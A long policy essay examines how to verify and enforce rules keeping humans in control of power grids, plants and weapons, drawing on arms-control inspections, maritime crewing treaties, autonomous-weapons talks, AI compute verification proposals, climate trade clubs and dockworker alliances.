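If another state alleges that a weapon acted alone, the accused state gives the inspectors its record of that attack. The inspectors recompute the record's hash, compare it with the one they hold, and check that the order came before the shot. Anyone who stole the inspectors' database would get only meaningless strings, so the state reveals no military secrets unless it has to answer an accusation.

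A hash proves that nobody altered a record after the box sealed it, but it doesn't prove that the record was true. In 2013, faking the video would have taken an actor, but software can now generate a fake before the box seals it, so the box would need its own camera. Gubrud and Altmann acknowledge that it is difficult to prove who gave a command.

Their scheme also covers only weapons that carry the boxes. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann propose using routine inspections and national intelligence to find the others. They argue that powerful autonomous weapons would need extensive testing, which a state would struggle to hide.

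### A version for the power grid

A grid version could apply when a line goes back into service. Automatic protection would still open circuit breakers without human approval, since it has to act in a fraction of a second, but every closing would need a sealed order from the control room. One box would be at the operator's console and another at the breaker. If the breakers had closed 10,000 times in a year and the inspector held only 9,940 matching orders, the utility would have to explain 60 closings.

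At 40 bytes for each hash and its timestamp, those for 10,000 orders would take up 400 kilobytes, less than many photographs. The inspector could also pick some hashes at random and ask to see the records behind them. The utility would not know which ones the inspector would choose, so it would have to keep every record accurate.

A nominal operator would easily pass this check, because the records would show a person pressing a button 10,000 times. They would also show what was on the screen and for how long. This is better evidence than a roster, but it does not prove that the operator exercised judgment.

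A simpler design would use a switch that must be closed by hand. An inspector can see that the switch has no motor, but no one can reliably rule out a hidden mode in software. The utility could no longer restore that line remotely, so customers would have to wait for a crew to drive to the site. The design would suit a few important lines where an hour's delay is tolerable. It would also have to keep robots from turning the handle.

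### Inspections between rival states

Inspections are useful to a rival state to the extent that they change its confidence that the other side is complying. In the assurance game described earlier, a government that put the expected harm *d* at 1.25 had to be more than 80% sure that its rival would comply. Suppose it starts out 50% sure and believes a cheating rival would leave 20% of shifts empty. If ten random visits find every post filled, its confidence should rise to about 90%, because a cheating rival would have only an 11% chance of passing. If it instead suspects that a cheating rival would fill its posts with nominal operators, the same ten visits should leave its confidence at 50%.

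Fujimoto and Benz explain that nuclear arms control can be verified more reliably than rules on AI because its inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts from either side can check. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, for example, a neutron detector could distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. They find no equivalent for AI systems, since methods for interpreting a neural network are not mature enough to give evidence that all experts would accept. A staffing rule is partly physical because inspectors can count the people present, but they have no way to measure whether those people are in control.

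The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to make them. Its inspectors measure the material, compare it with the operator's accounts, and install seals and cameras. One of their goals is to detect the loss of 8 kg of plutonium, roughly enough for a first bomb, within a month if the plutonium is in a readily usable form. The aim is to raise the alarm before the state can finish a weapon. Inspectors verifying a staffing treaty would likewise need to detect violations before a state could run its infrastructure without people, but they would not need to catch every empty shift.

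IAEA inspections also show that inspectors can miss violations if they check only what a state declares. Before 1991, Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while the agency inspected its declared material. Governments responded with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to more places, often at short notice. A state could similarly evade a staffing rule by staffing every plant it declares and building unstaffed ones elsewhere.

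The United States and China, whose compliance would matter most, are nuclear-weapon states and accept IAEA safeguards only at civilian sites they choose to offer. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted more intrusive inspection from each other under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which let each side's inspectors watch the gate of a factory in the other's country for 13 years. But both sides wanted that treaty, and New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026 with no replacement in force.

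### Verifying agreements on AI

Proposals for verifying AI agreements mostly concern computing power. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would keep enough information about each training run to explain the snapshots, and inspectors would examine a sample of chips. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could stockpile chips secretly. Like Gubrud and Altmann, Shavit combines evidence that is hard to alter with records that the inspected party keeps until someone asks for them.

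*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), by Akash Wasil and colleagues, reviews ten methods, including satellite images, energy monitoring, whistleblowers and inspections of data centres. Neither paper deals with staffing, and a chip's log cannot show whether a technician or a robot replaced a failed power supply. But if states had already agreed to limit computing, inspectors who entered a data centre to count chips could count technicians on the same visit, which would make a human-operation mandate much cheaper to verify.

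Satellite images could also help verify that workers are present. If a firm claims that a plant has 500 workers a shift, the images should show buses, full car parks or housing nearby. They would not show a single certified operator in a control room, so they could help enforce a rule that requires large numbers of workers but not one that requires one person per site.

### Secrecy

States would resist inspections that helped an attacker. A control-room log shows which lines the grid depends on, and even a badge log can be dangerous. The Peach Bottom log showed that no inspector was in the room for 27 minutes in the middle of the night, and a saboteur with a similar log for operators would know when to strike. A rival's inspectors might also learn commercial secrets at chip plants.

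The most useful evidence is generally the most sensitive. Counting people through a gate reveals little, watching a drill reveals how a crew responds to a fault, and planting errors requires access to the control software itself. A government would probably not give a rival that access. It might accept inspectors from a neutral country, or let its own regulator run the tests while foreign observers watched on a simulator, though those observers would have to trust that the simulator matched the plant.

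Sealed records reduce the conflict because the inspected state reveals their contents only when challenged, but a rival could still make accusations just to see the records. A treaty could limit each side to a fixed number of challenges a year, though this would leave some suspicions unresolved.

### Counting robots

A reader of Understanding AI proposed a ban on dexterous robots, which would rely on inspectors being able to recognise them. Gubrud and Altmann similarly argue that a complete ban on armed vehicles without a crew would be straightforward to verify, because most such vehicles have no room for people. By analogy, a plant with no control room, toilets or walkways is plainly not meant for people, though a plant that has them might still run without anyone.

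Inspectors could recognise a capable robot by its parts if Lee is right that hands and batteries hold robots back. But Cotra thinks the main obstacle is software, in which case an update could turn a clumsy humanoid into a competent mechanic with no visible change. Inspectors would then have to count every robot with suitable arms and hands, including ones that are harmless today. Governments would object to limits on these robots because they also load lorries and clean hospitals.

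Robots take time to build. If a country needed a million of them to replace the people in its mines, power stations and chip plants, and its factories made 100,000 a year, the replacement would take ten years, and inspectors at the factory gates would have most of that time to notice. A country could hide 1,000 robots, but they would replace few workers. Inspectors would get no such warning of a software update that removed the operators' confirmations. A treaty between rivals would therefore be easier to verify if it protected physical jobs that software alone could not take over, such as repairing pumps and replacing transformers, and left on-screen approvals to national regulators.

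## International conventions on human control and staffing

Governments have agreed for decades on minimum qualifications for ships' crews, and rival powers follow the same rules, but governments have agreed on much less about autonomous weapons and nuclear launch. No treaty yet requires states to keep people in grid control rooms, data centres or chip plants, so these precedents are the best evidence of what states might accept.

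### Certificates and crew numbers at sea

In 1978 a conference of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted the STCW convention on training, certification and watchkeeping for seafarers. It sets minimum standards for masters, officers and other crew. The current version also requires the officer in charge of the navigational watch to be physically present on the bridge or in a "directly associated location" such as the chartroom.

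The first version left so much to each government that two certificates of the same rank could represent very different training. A 1995 revision required each party to report on its training system to the IMO and commission an independent evaluation at least every five years. The IMO's Maritime Safety Committee then lists the parties that have shown they comply. The committee approved new editions of that list and of the record of evaluations in May, according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026).

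A country gains little by staying out of STCW, the convention on seafarer training and certification, because port inspectors must give ships from non-member states "no more favourable treatment" than those of members. Governments can also refuse to recognise another country's certificates. EU inspectors had found faults in Philippine maritime training since 2006, and in 2021 the European Commission warned that it might withdraw recognition. About 50,000 masters and officers on EU-flagged ships depended on the Philippine certificates. The Philippines reformed its system, and in 2023 the Commission decided to keep accepting them.

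STCW covers the quality of a crew. A separate treaty, the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), governs its size by requiring each ship to carry a minimum safe manning document. The owner proposes how many people of each rank the ship needs, and the flag state approves the figure. The UK Maritime and Coastguard Agency's guidance, *Merchant Shipping Notice 1868 Amendment 1*, tells owners to work out the skills each function requires and to minimise fatigue.

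SOLAS does not set a minimum crew size, and open registries that compete for shipowners' business have a reason to approve small crews. An inspector can detain a ship that has 13 people aboard when its safe manning document requires 14, but if the flag state later approves a document for ten, the same inspector will let the ship sail with ten. States have therefore kept control over how many people must be aboard a ship, although they have given up some control over who may serve on it.

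### A master who need not be aboard

In May 2026 the IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) for ships that sail autonomously or under remote control. The code took effect on 1 July and applies to cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface* (2026). It excludes warships and other government ships on non-commercial service.

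The code is not binding. The IMO plans to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032, according to its *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human* (2026). Several delegations called those dates unrealistic and suggested 2036. States are supposed to test the voluntary code first and report what they learn, but the working group ran out of time to discuss how, and the committee passed the task to its December session.

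Under the code, every autonomous ship should have a human master who is able to intervene and who is responsible for the ship "even if not on board", as IMO put it. Crew and remote operators should be able to understand the system's outputs, override it, and have "ample time" to grasp a situation before they take over. On paper, this protects against operators who are in charge in name only better than most of the national laws on driverless vehicles do.

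In *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, a legal analysis of an advanced draft of the Code, Friedman (2026) saw a contradiction in defining an autonomous function as one that needs no human intervention and then requiring human oversight of it. Friedman also found it unclear whether the remote centre could run without people. The adopted text settles part of this by defining a remote operator as "a qualified person". But it also allows the "agent" supervising an action to be a human or software, so software could supervise other software while one person was responsible for the result.

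The committee's treatment of STCW matters more for a human-operation mandate. It reaffirmed a provision that lets a flag state designate a remote centre as a location directly associated with the bridge. When that phrase entered the convention in the 1995 revision, it described a room near the wheel. It can now describe an office on another continent. One delegation objected that nobody had enough experience of remote centres to decide this. The new reading did not change the convention's text, and no parliament had to ratify it. A port state could still reject the new reading, since the code is voluntary.

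The remaining protections also depend heavily on the flag state:

- A remote centre should have a separate manning document for each ship it operates. If it runs several, each flag state involved should approve a joint plan for keeping watch. Those governments will in effect decide how many ships one person may supervise.
- Flag states "may" apply STCW's training standards to people in the centre. The IMO intends to write mandatory standards later. For crewless workboats, the UK Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *MGN 703* asks owners to allocate enough remote operators to keep watch for the whole voyage, without giving a number.
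- Ships should keep data logs for at least 30 days and show them to the flag state and accident investigators on request. A container ship sailing from Shanghai to Rotterdam around the Cape of Good Hope can take longer than that, so a log kept for the minimum period might no longer cover the first days of the voyage on arrival.
- The certificate lapses if the ship changes flag, so the new flag state has to satisfy itself that the ship complies. An owner could still choose a flag state that is easily satisfied.

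Under the code, autonomous ships should be as safe as conventional ones. Owners meet the standard if they can show this, however few people remain. During the talks, the Cook Islands asked what would happen to the many seafarers from developing countries who would need other work. The code's purpose does not include protecting those jobs or keeping ships dependent on people.

### Drivers and pilots in older treaties

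A binding treaty has already relaxed the requirement for a human driver on the road. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic still states that every moving vehicle "shall have a driver", but since July 2022 an amendment has deemed that requirement satisfied when the vehicle uses an automated driving system that complies with domestic law.

The equivalent rule for aircraft has lasted better. Article 8 of the 1944 Chicago Convention prohibits flying an aircraft without a pilot over another country without that country's special authorisation. The country below bears the danger and can close its airspace, so it has both a reason and a means to enforce the rule. Countries have no comparable control over an unstaffed power station in a neighbouring country, because it does not enter their territory.

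### Autonomous weapons talks in Geneva

Since 2014, states have met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to discuss weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision. The convention is a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts took over the talks in 2017 and agreed in 2019 on non-binding guiding principles, including that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons.

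The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, wanted states to conclude a binding instrument by the end of 2026, but they did not. On 21 November, after a five-day review conference, the treaty's members gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. According to Anews, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that states had not given a clear mandate to negotiate one. It wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and to restrict the rest.

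Most governments support some kind of agreement. In October, 163 states in the General Assembly's disarmament committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. Roughly 100 have wanted it to be legally binding.

The main opponents have objected for different reasons:

- The United States has preferred voluntary commitments, such as a political declaration on military AI that it launched in 2023. It voted for General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024, then against one in 2025, after a change of administration.
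- Russia argues that the existing law of war is sufficient and that no other forum should take up the subject. It has voted against the resolutions since 2023.
- Israel also regards existing law as adequate. It abstained in the first two years and voted against in 2025.

The Geneva talks decide by consensus, so one government can block what 163 others want. Under the 1980 treaty, each protocol binds only the states that consent to it, so a government can weaken a text and then decline to sign it.

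At the IMO, by contrast, a state that dislikes a shipping rule has to assemble a coalition to stop it. The IMO can adopt amendments to SOLAS by a two-thirds vote, and they then take effect on a set date unless more than a third of the parties, or parties with at least half the world's tonnage, object. In May, an IMO committee also voted on a bitterly disputed matter, adopting by roll call a resolution on Iran's actions in the Strait of Hormuz.

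Supporters of consensus argue that it keeps the countries with the most advanced weapons in the negotiations. In 1997, a group of governments frustrated with the consensus-based Geneva process negotiated a complete ban on anti-personnel mines outside it. The ban's members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. In 2025, Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice that they would leave, citing the threat from Russia.

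A landmine treaty saves lives in the countries that obey it, even if others refuse to join. A convention on staffing critical infrastructure would achieve less without the largest industrial powers, because AI could become self-sufficient in a single country that stayed out. The case for going ahead without the objectors is therefore weaker for infrastructure than for mines.

Definitions have also caused problems. China has proposed banning only weapons that meet a strict set of criteria, including that nobody can stop them once they start. A weapon with an abort button would fall outside that ban, even if people could rarely use the button in time. A staffing treaty that banned only plants "without any human control" would leave the same gap, because a plant could comply by giving one person a stop switch.

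### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but did not issue a joint statement. On 16 November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should maintain control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This position was recorded in an account of the meeting, but the two leaders did not sign a text, define control or set up a way to check compliance.

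The statement also covers less than the American pledge of 2022, which applied to informing a nuclear decision as well as carrying it out. The Lima wording would not rule out an early-warning system that used AI to alert Xi or an American president to incoming missiles.

In late 2025 more than 110 states supported a General Assembly resolution asking nuclear powers to preserve human control over command systems that use AI. The United States and Russia voted against it. The United States already required human control in its own policy, so its vote suggests that governments will follow a practice at home and still refuse to let other countries set its terms.

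On 25 September 2026, after Donald Trump met Xi, the US government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue with China. Washington calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November. A dialogue does not commit either side to any limits, though the 2024 talks came only six months before the nuclear statement. An incident channel could help a future staffing agreement, because a government that suspected a breach could ask about it before retaliating.

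### What states gave up

| Agreement | What states gave up | How others would notice a breach | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| STCW certificates | The right to send out crews below a common standard | Port inspectors check certificates | Hardly any shipping nation |
| Safe-manning documents | Little, since each flag state approves its own numbers | Port inspectors compare the crew with the document | Hardly any shipping nation |
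| Autonomous-ship code | Nothing binding | The flag state's surveys and the ship's logs | Warships, and any state that ignores it |
| Autonomous weapons talks | Nothing yet | No agreed method | The United States, Russia and Israel have opposed binding rules |
| Nuclear statement of 2024 | Little, since both said they already kept humans in control | No agreed method | All other nuclear powers |
| US-China AI dialogue | Nothing beyond a promise to talk | No limit to breach | All other states |

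States conceded the most under STCW, where a foreign ship with an incompetent crew could run aground on their coast and port inspectors could catch the problem. The convention also had commercial winners because it raised costs for competitors that had saved money on training. The nuclear statement shows that the two strongest rivals can agree on human control, but only where neither wanted to remove humans anyway.

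Infrastructure companies that would lose money by keeping human staff are closer to the weapons case. If both governments kept their human grid operators for their own reasons, they could probably agree to say so. Agreement would be much harder once one government had started removing its operators.

### What an infrastructure convention would need

No government appears to have proposed a convention on staffing critical infrastructure to preserve human control. Two existing treaties resemble such a convention in some respects.

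The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety, whose parties include the United States, Russia and China, requires "sufficient numbers of qualified staff" at every nuclear installation throughout its life. Each government decides what is sufficient and defends its record at a meeting of the parties every three years. Other governments can question that record but cannot impose penalties. A convention for power grids could begin in the same way, and rival states might well sign it, but it would do little to stop a government that wanted to automate.

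The second is the International Labour Organization's 1973 convention on dock work, adopted in response to the spread of shipping containers. It gives registered dockworkers priority for port jobs and asks governments to ensure they have regular work or a minimum income. About two dozen countries ratified it, but the United States and China did not. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Spain's system, which made port companies hire from a pool of registered dockworkers, restricted the companies' freedom to set up business. A staffing convention would need an explicit exception from trade and competition law, or a court might strike down the measures that implement it.

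Its drafters could draw other lessons from the shipping and road treaties. The convention should list the posts that require a person and set a minimum number for each, instead of leaving the figure to the state that benefits from a low one. For physical work, it should say that the person must be on the site, because a later committee could reinterpret a phrase such as "directly associated location". The text should also state that its purpose is to keep infrastructure dependent on people, so that proving a machine safe would not be enough to comply.

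Adding required posts to the treaty should be easier than removing them. An amendment that adds posts could take effect automatically unless enough states object, as at the IMO, while one that removes them could require each party to ratify it. This would make the treaty harder to weaken, but governments unsure how quickly machines will improve would be more reluctant to join.

Deciding when the convention takes effect would also be difficult. STCW required ratification by 25 states with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. Suppose an infrastructure treaty used electricity generation instead. China generates about a third of the world's electricity and the United States about a seventh, so the other countries, with just over half, could bring the treaty into force without either of them. A 90% threshold would require both to ratify, so either could block it. The 1996 treaty banning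 nuclear tests requires ratification by 44 named states and is still not in force. A better compromise might be a lower threshold for the duty to staff existing sites and a higher one for costly limits on new construction.

Time may be the greatest obstacle. The IMO began reviewing rules for autonomous ships in 2018 and hopes to have a binding code in force in 2032, 14 years later. If the Geneva experts finish on schedule in 2028, they too will have taken 14 years since the first talks, and states will still have to ratify any protocol. Infrastructure talks that opened in 2027 and took as long would end in 2041, several years after Cotra thinks AI is likely to have become self-sufficient. Governments can move faster when the largest producers want a deal. They signed the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals in 1987, and it was in force by January 1989.

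## Trade clubs and access to markets

Governments could form a trade club without waiting for a universal convention. Its members would keep human operators in their own critical infrastructure and penalise imports from countries that did not. An outside government could reject the rule, but it would have to weigh the gains from automating against lost sales in club countries.

### How a tariff changes the choice to join

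The best-developed model of such a club comes from climate policy. William Nordhaus's *Climate Clubs* (2015) starts with the problem of free riding. A country that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost, while the rest of the world gets most of the benefit. In his simplified version, a country acting alone accepts a carbon price equal to its share of the world economy times the global harm from a ton of carbon dioxide. If a ton does $25 of harm, a country with a tenth of the world economy will accept a price of $2.50. Across real countries, the voluntary price averages about 12% of the efficient price.

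Treaties without penalties do little better, because each member gains by leaving and letting the others carry on. In the simplest version of the model, the only stable groups have two or three members. When Nordhaus simulated the Kyoto climate treaty with its original members and no penalties, it collapsed every time. A human-operation mandate invites free riding too. A country that keeps operators in its chip plants pays their wages, but any reduction in the danger from self-sufficient AI protects other countries too.

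In Nordhaus's club, members adopt a minimum carbon price and charge the same percentage tariff on everything they import from non-members. His example is the United States deciding whether to join when all the other rich countries have joined and the carbon price is $25.

| Tariff on outsiders | US gain per year if it joins | US gain per year if it stays out | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −$1.2 billion | $7.0 billion | Stay out |
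| 4% | $35.5 billion | −$8.6 billion | Join |

Most of the gain from joining comes from charging the tariff to countries still outside, and this tariff gain would shrink as they joined. Even without it, the United States would be $7.4 billion a year better off inside the club.

Nordhaus tested 44 combinations of four carbon prices and tariffs from zero to 10%. He called a club stable if no group of countries could do better by joining or leaving it.

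| Carbon price per ton | Result |
|---|---|
| $12.50 or $25 | All regions join at tariffs of about 2 to 3% |
| $50 | The club achieves over 90% of the possible gains at tariffs of 5% or more |
| $100 | Most countries stay out unless the tariff is near 10%, and some stay out even then |

Without a tariff, no country joined, whatever the carbon price. Membership never settled in six combinations of price and tariff, three at $50 with low tariffs and three at $100 with high tariffs. The cost of joining rises steeply with the carbon price, but the tariff costs an outsider the same at any price. At medium tariffs, a $100 target produced a lower average carbon price than a $50 target because so many countries stayed out. A club that required human operators at every substation might likewise end up with fewer operators than one that required them only at a few critical sites.

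Nordhaus assumed in his model that outsiders do not retaliate. He presented the model as an extended example rather than a proposal, and warned of the danger to the world trading system.

### The ban on trade in ozone-depleting chemicals

The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with non-members from the start. The original *Article 4*, published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), required members to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect. From 1993, it also barred developing-country members from exporting the chemicals to non-members. Members had to list products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and stop importing those products from non-members.

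Twenty-four countries signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and by 2009 every country in the United Nations had ratified it. The contribution of its trade restrictions to that growth is disputed. Duncan Brack, who wrote a book on the protocol's trade rules, found that the negotiators disagreed afterwards about the restrictions' main purpose. Some thought it was to bring countries in, while others thought it was to stop factories moving abroad and regarded wider membership as a side effect.

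South Korea, which joined in 1992, is often cited as a country that the trade measures persuaded. But in 1990 the members had also agreed to create a fund to help poorer countries pay for the change, and China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Chemical companies were also developing substitutes in those years. The trade ban probably helped, but nobody can say how many countries it would have brought in without the money and the substitutes.

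The protocol's trade rules did not extend to goods made with the chemicals but not containing them. UNEP's *Restrictions on trade with non-parties* lists a decision on whether to ban such goods, and the members concluded in 1993 that a ban was not feasible. Similarly, inspecting a chip would not show how its plant was staffed.

The protocol let non-members trade freely if they followed its rules and supplied data to prove it. The same exemption would suit a staffing club well. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips but cannot join UN treaties, so a club that penalised all non-signatories would punish Taiwan no matter how many operators it employed.

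### What it takes to measure a foreign factory

The European Union now charges importers for carbon emitted during production abroad. Its carbon border adjustment mechanism, which took full effect on 1 January 2026, covers steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, electricity and hydrogen. The charge is meant to make foreign producers bear a carbon cost similar to the one EU producers pay.

National Law Review's *Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2026) explains that foreign producers calculate emissions for each plant and an accredited verifier checks the figures. The verifier must visit the plant in the first year and then at least once every two years. When real data is missing, importers can use a default value for the product and country, with a mark-up that rises over time.

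The default value is worth copying because it puts the burden of proof on the producer. A staffing club could treat every foreign plant as unstaffed until its owner showed otherwise. The visits are a less useful model because a verifier can check a year's emissions against fuel purchases, but a visit every two years would show little about who worked the shifts in between.

Producers can also send the EU the output of their cleanest plants and sell the rest elsewhere. Mondaq's *EU’s CBAM Downstream Extension And Anti-Circumvention Amendments* (2026) reports that EU governments wanted specific rules against this "resource shuffling". A robot maker with ten factories could do the same by staffing two and exporting only their output to the club. The other eight would run without people. The club would keep out their goods but would not keep AI dependent on human labour.

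In December 2026 the EU's governments and parliament provisionally agreed to add 417 more processed goods to the bloc's carbon border charge (CBAM) from 2028, according to The Brussels Times' *EU agrees to tighten carbon rules with new taxes on imports*. Otherwise importers could avoid the charge on steel by buying simple steel products made abroad. SteelOrbis' *EU Council and Parliament reach agreement on CBAM extension* puts the value of covered imports at €265 billion a year after the change, up from €111 billion. Products qualify only if carbon costs are at least 5% of their total cost. A staffing club that copied this threshold would cover almost nothing, since in the earlier example the required operators cost 0.1% of a site's revenue.

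Some trading partners have adapted to the EU's carbon border charge, and others have objected to it. Turkey adopted binding rules for its own carbon market in August 2026. Norway and Iceland join the EU scheme in January 2027, when Britain starts a similar charge. Britain and the EU agreed in November to link their carbon markets so that each can exempt the other's goods (SteelOrbis' *UK plans CBAM exemptions for EU, EEA and Switzerland from January 2027* (2026)). India and China have criticised the EU charge, and Russia brought a complaint to the World Trade Organization in 2025.

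This is encouraging for a club, though the charge did not cause all of it. Britain already had a carbon market, and Turkey has its own target of net zero emissions by 2053. The charge does give Turkey a direct reason to collect a carbon price itself, because importers can deduct what producers have already paid at home. They can deduct only what remains after refunds and free allowances, according to SteelOrbis' *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM*. A staffing club would need a comparable test to avoid giving credit for operators who are there in name only.

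### Certifying countries instead of goods

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies, to avoid tracing each product. The organization would check whether a country had adopted the agreed safety standards in law and could enforce them. Certified countries would refuse imports whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries specialised chips.

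The proposal borrows from aviation, shipping and finance. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other countries meet international safety standards, and can bar airlines from those that don't. China accepts foreign flight crews' licences only if they meet the international minimum. Financial regulators have a similar system against money laundering, and the share of countries complying with its 40 recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. But Trager and colleagues note that trends in money laundering are hard to measure, so nobody knows how much crime this prevented.

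They also suggest making enforcement of the trade penalties a condition of certification, so that a government that stopped enforcing them would lose its own certificate. This is meant to address the problem that punishing a rule-breaker usually takes political effort, which each government would rather leave to the others. The weakness is that if a key market left, others might follow and the system could unravel.

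If the proposal were applied to human operation, the certifier would check whether a country's law specified which posts needed a person, whether inspectors visited without warning, and whether an operator's refusal stopped the machine. Certifying the whole country would stop firms from shuffling between staffed and unstaffed plants. It would also penalise an honest factory in an uncertified country, and the certifier would face great pressure not to fail the United States or China. The proposal covers only civilian AI, so a country could keep its certificate while running unstaffed plants under a military exemption.

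### Goods that a customs officer can stop

Machines and robots suit a border rule best because they are bulky, they usually carry serial numbers, and a buyer can find out which factory made them. Chips are harder to police because one phone may contain dozens of them from several countries. A club could start with chips sold on their own or inside servers, since chips make up much of a server's value.

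Governments can also tax imported electricity, and the EU applies its carbon charge to imported power whatever the quantity. But most countries use nearly all their power at home. Nordhaus makes this point about coal-fired electricity in the United States, which exports less than 1% of the power it generates. A duty on electricity would therefore give most governments hardly any reason to keep people in their grid control rooms.

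Computing services do not pass through customs, so a bank in Paris can freely rent time in an unstaffed data hall abroad. The club would have to regulate buyers, for example by forbidding companies in its territory to rent computing from uncertified countries. Large firms would probably comply, because their auditors would see the contracts. But an AI developer outside the club could still use an unstaffed data hall for its own work.

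A uniform tariff avoids much of this problem because it can apply to goods unrelated to the violation. For example, the club could tax shoes and furniture imported from a country until that country put operators back in its power stations.

### A tariff against an unstaffed factory

Suppose a staffed factory makes a pump for $100, and a factory outside the club makes the same pump for less because it employs nobody. The tariff needed to cancel that price advantage in the club depends on how much the unstaffed factory saves.

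| Saving from having no staff | Cost of the pump | Tariff that brings it back to $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $99 | 1.0% |
| 5% | $95 | 5.3% |
| 20% | $80 | 25% |
| 50% | $50 | 100% |

A mandate limited to chokepoints might cost a factory about 1%, and a tariff of the size Nordhaus studied would easily cover that. But the savings from running without staff may grow. If the unstaffed factory started out making a pump for $95 and cut its costs by 10% a year, while the staffed factory's cost stayed at $100, the unstaffed factory's pump would cost about $56 after five years, and the tariff would have to rise to 78% to close the gap.

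The tariff also does not affect the factory's other sales. A country with a $1 trillion economy might export $150 billion of goods a year to the club. If its exporters absorbed all of a 5% tariff by cutting their prices, they would lose about $7 billion a year, which is enough to deter the country from dropping a staffing rule that costs it $1 billion. But if full automation would add five percentage points to its growth, the country would gain $50 billion in the first year alone and would accept the tariff. In the climate model, too, small tariffs supported a modest rule but not an expensive one.

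### Judging goods by how they were made

World trade law generally forbids a country to favour some suppliers of the same product over others. Lawyers have argued for decades about whether identical products made by different methods count as the same.

The closest precedent is a United States ban on shrimp from countries that did not require fishing boats to use nets that let sea turtles escape. Like the proposal by Trager and colleagues, the American law certified countries. In 1998 the WTO's appeals body accepted that protecting turtles could justify such a ban, but ruled against the way the United States applied it. American officials had demanded essentially the same rules everywhere, and had negotiated seriously with some exporters but not others. The United States then began accepting comparably effective programmes, and in 2001 the appeals body upheld the revised measure.

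The shrimp ban relied on an exception for conserving natural resources. A staffing club would probably need the exception for measures necessary to protect human life or health. According to Trager and colleagues, a panel would weigh four things:

- how important the goal is
- how much the measure contributes to it
- how far the measure restricts trade
- whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available

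They think controls based on agreed international standards would probably pass if they were effective. Staffing rules would be less likely to pass. The club would have to show that an operator in a foreign substation makes people safer elsewhere, and an opponent could argue that an emergency shutdown switch would do as well.

A uniform tariff that taxes a country's shoes to punish it for unstaffed power stations would be even harder to defend. Nordhaus thought his own tariff would conflict with existing law, and that fitting it into an exception would make it less legitimate. He wanted governments to amend trade law to permit the tariff and forbid retaliation. WTO members normally decide by consensus, so a country that expected to face the tariff could block the amendment. A government could instead invoke the security exception, or appeal a lost case to the WTO's appeals body, which has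 no members to hear it, but its opponents could use the same tactics to protect their retaliation.

### Dockworkers across borders

Dockworkers are trying to build a private version of a trade club that uses strikes instead of tariffs. In 2023, Harold Daggett, head of the American East Coast dockworkers' union, the ILA, called for global action against companies that automate ports (S&P Global's *ILA chief calls for global union fight against port, maritime automation* (2023)). He singled out the shipping company Maersk over its projects on the West Coast, where the ILA does not represent the workers.

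In November 2025 the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) and the International Dockworkers Council held a conference in Lisbon with union members from more than 60 countries (Random Lengths News' *People Over Profit* (2025)). Delegates adopted a resolution creating a Global Maritime Alliance, whose members pledged joint job actions against companies that invest in "machines over workers", according to the ILA's *Global Union Dockworkers Sign Historic “Lisbon Summit Resolution” That Creates World-Wide Alliance* (2025). Glenn Spencer (2025) of the US Chamber of Commerce, which represents employers, described this as a call for coordinated strikes at ports worldwide and warned that they could paralyse the world economy.

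Dockworkers could help enforce staffing rules abroad because a few companies run terminals on many coasts. If one of these companies opened an unstaffed terminal in Asia, dockworkers in New York could refuse to handle its ships, without customs officers having to measure anything.

American law is a serious obstacle to unions that refuse to handle cargo. In 1980 the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) refused to handle Soviet cargo to protest the invasion of Afghanistan. Two years later the Supreme Court held that this was an illegal secondary boycott, meaning pressure on a company that was not party to the dispute. Cargo would also move from a striking port to ports where unions kept working. China, which has some of the largest automated terminals, allows no independent unions.

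The ILA has struggled even to enforce its own contract. It sued Virginia's port authority over automated cranes that the port's operating company had installed in Norfolk without consulting the union. A federal judge dismissed the case, mainly on technical grounds, so the union can file again (Chirls, in *Court dismisses longshore union lawsuit against Virginia ports over automation*). The alliance does not appear to have called a joint strike since Lisbon.

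### If a major power stays outside

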